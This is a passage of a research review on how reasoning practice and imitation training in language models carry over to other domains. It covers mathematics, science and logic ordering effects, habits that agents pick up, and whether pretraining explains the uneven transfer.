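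Harder exercises in one domain can also do more harm in others. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and another mostly on hard ones. The model trained mostly on hard problems scored 21.7% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 15.8% for the other model. But it scored 73.1% on HumanEval, a test of easier programming tasks, which was 9.2 points lower than the other model. Scores on harder programming tasks differed much less. Proposers that set exercises at the edge of a solver's ability, as in Absolute Zero, might therefore weaken the solver's easier skills in other domains, though this experiment didn't involve self-set exercises.

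The order of practice matters as well. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained models on two domains in succession and compared them with models that practised only one:

| Practice | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| One domain only | 82.8% | 38.3% |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3% | 40.8% |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8% | 25.4% |

When the model practised science and then mathematics, its science score fell back almost to chance, and it did worse in mathematics than if it had never practised science. Practising science either before or after logic lowered the logic score, but mixing the two domains avoided this. Practising a mixture of all three domains gave scores of 80.4% in mathematics, 40.0% in science and 95.4% in logic, compared with 78.2%, 27.0% and 63.8% when the model practised science first, then mathematics, then logic. These results come from one small model, but they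 suggest that a developer who adds skills one at a time should keep testing the old ones.

*Breaking Barriers* (2025) and Huan and colleagues (2025) reached opposite conclusions about whether mathematics practice usually helps or harms other skills. *Breaking Barriers* measured a model every 100 steps as it practised mathematics. The model improved at mathematics throughout, while its average in other domains stayed below the starting level. The gains became more specialised with longer practice. After 100 steps, the changes were small, at +1.7 points in mathematics and −0.3 in other domains, but the gap widened until about 600 steps, one pass through the exercises, and then stabilised.

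### Practice compared with imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found much more positive transfer. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, with rewards for right answers, and another to imitate a larger model's correct solutions to the same problems. Their tests included tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation.

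| Test | Before training | After practice | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Common sense (MC-TACO) | 67.7% | 74.0% | 38.2% |
| Questions about a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |

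Both models improved greatly at mathematics, but only the one that practised kept its other skills. Huan and colleagues suggest that practice changes a model less than imitation does because the model learns from its own attempts, and they found that its token probabilities moved less. Their measure of change inside the network is weaker evidence for this explanation. On tasks that need little reasoning, it was 36.9 after practice and 38.2 after imitation, although the two models' performance on those tasks differed enormously.

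They also compared more than 20 existing models, and those trained by reinforcement learning transferred their mathematical gains more consistently than those trained by imitation. That comparison relied on a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain outside mathematics) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

The individual scores are better evidence than the index, which can be misleading because a small rise from a low score is a large relative gain. For the model that practised, the index on tasks that need little reasoning is 29.3, but it would be about 5 without the conversation questions, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Another model, which imitated shorter solutions, has an index of 741.5 on other reasoning tasks, largely because it improved so little at mathematics.

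Another experiment found a similar contrast between imitation and practice. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, with a program to check each one. They then tested it on recognising true theorems, which it had not practised. It recognised 27% before training and none after imitating example counterexamples, because every training statement was false and it had learned to offer a counterexample to everything. When it then practised with the program as grader, the figure rose to 65%.

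The choice of reward strongly affected that transfer. Another version received partial credit for counterexamples that met some of the conditions. It found just as many valid counterexamples (50%) but recognised only 34% of the true theorems. Two models can therefore perform equally well on the skill they practised but differ widely on a related one.

### Habits that carry over in agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a spreadsheet or a command line. Its actions leave a record, so researchers can look for habits that carry over from one domain to another, as well as higher scores.

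In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks that involved documents, calendars, files and web pages, but no software engineering. The model first imitated successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, another open model, and then practised with programs that checked its finished work. Afterwards, its score rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests work at a command line.

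Across 731 software tasks, the share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test also rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. It repeated fewer lookups, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. The reward didn't explicitly require tests, so the increase in testing is some of the best evidence that a habit of checking can carry over from one kind of work to another.

The study by Mehta and colleagues is weaker evidence that practice created the model's habit of testing its work. They didn't separate the effect of practice from that of imitation, so the model may have learned the habit from Kimi K2.6. They also completed only one full training run. And they work at Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in showing that such data has broad benefits.

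Models can also carry over the skill of using a tool from one domain to another. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) let Qwen2.5 models run Python code while practising mathematics. They tested models on WebInstruct, which includes questions from physics, biology and business. Access to Python lowered the score of an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model from 60.4% to 52.3%, but a model that had practised using Python on mathematics scored 73.6% with it.

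Chen, Yang and colleagues argue that the model learned a general pattern of tool use, and its number of tool calls did change similarly across subjects. But their main results don't include a model that practised the same mathematics without Python, so some of the gain may have come from the mathematics or from the reward for correct formatting.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's action. The training used only command-line responses, and the model's score at predicting these rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose by 11.5 points for software projects, 11.8 for search and 5.0 for other tools. The paper attributes this to the model learning general knowledge of how environments behave. But the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, which seems very fast for learning such knowledge. The model may instead have learned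 how to present predictions it could already make.

Smaller experiments with games also suggest that gains carry over. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trained agents on sequences of tasks in an altered version of FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid. The agents also improved in an alchemy game and a simulated command line, though the paper calls its results preliminary.

### Does pretraining explain the pattern?

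Cheng et al. and Yang, Wang et al. both attribute uneven transfer to what models are pretrained on. Pretraining data includes a lot of mathematics and code, so almost any reasoning practice can bring out those skills, but it includes few logic-grid puzzles, so models have to learn to solve these by practising on them.

Mathematics improved after almost every kind of practice, and even after random rewards in some Qwen models. Cheng and colleagues compared pass@k before and after practice on a mixture of all their domains. On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, as we would expect if practice had mainly made existing skills more reliable. But on Zebra puzzles, the trained models could solve problems that the base models couldn't solve even with repeated attempts.

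But a domain can be common in pretraining and still gain little from practice in other domains. In the Guru experiments, such practice raised scores on easy mathematics and programming tests much more than on two harder ones, the AIME and LiveCodeBench. It also hardly improved simulation (predicting a program's output), even though pretraining includes huge amounts of code. This may be because people publish many programs but rarely write out each step of running one, though that revises the pretraining explanation to fit the result.

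The explanation also doesn't predict when practice will harm other skills. Programming is well represented in pretraining, but practice on Countdown more than halved the base model's programming score. Rich pretraining in a skill may determine how much practice on other tasks can improve it, while narrow exercises, rigid formats and a poor order of training determine how much it declines.

Neither research group measured how often each domain appeared in the models' pretraining data. Without that measure, researchers can easily label a domain "rich" or "poor" based only on whether it improved. They could test the explanation on a model with public training data, or add a known number of puzzles to pretraining and see whether later practice in mathematics improves puzzle-solving more. It would be simpler to measure what the model can already do when given worked examples or many attempts.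 That would show the skill that practice could bring out, without guessing from the domain's name.

Most of these experiments also used Qwen models. Llama's weaker results in Absolute Zero and *Reasoning Gym* are consistent with the pretraining explanation, but they are also consistent with the finding by Gandhi and colleagues that Qwen starts with better problem-solving habits, so we can't distinguish between the two explanations from these data.

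### What follows for self-graded practice

In nearly all of these experiments, including Absolute Zero, the rewards for reasoning practice came from outside checks or known answers, so the results don't show that practice transfers equally well when a model grades itself.

The few direct results for self-grading show little transfer. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, self-graded practice on open-ended questions made little difference to performance on Knights and Knaves puzzles, and Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model became slightly worse at grade-school mathematics. Vision-Zero brought small gains, but software rather than the model graded its votes.

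How accurate the grades have to be probably depends on what transfers. A model can learn a readable format and gain better access to its existing knowledge even from random rewards, so it could plausibly do the same from rough self-grading. A checking habit is more likely to spread to other domains if the grades favour answers that the model has actually checked. To learn a new method and use it elsewhere, a model would need grades that reliably distinguish that method from ones that only look right. No experiment here tests these differences directly.

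Mistakes could also carry over, as they do between problems in Ding's theory of collapse. But the damage doesn't always reach other skills. When the filter let mistakes through, Pu and colleagues' model could lose the skill it was practising even though its average score on a broad set of tests didn't fall.

These experiments also leave out much of what models do. Huan and colleagues tested conversation and instruction-following, but not prose quality. The reasoning and agent studies tested models on text, while Vision-Zero trained and tested them on images. To measure transfer between text and vision, researchers could have a model practise logic puzzles in text, then test it on the same kind of puzzle in pictures. They would also need to test separately whether the model reads the pictures correctly.
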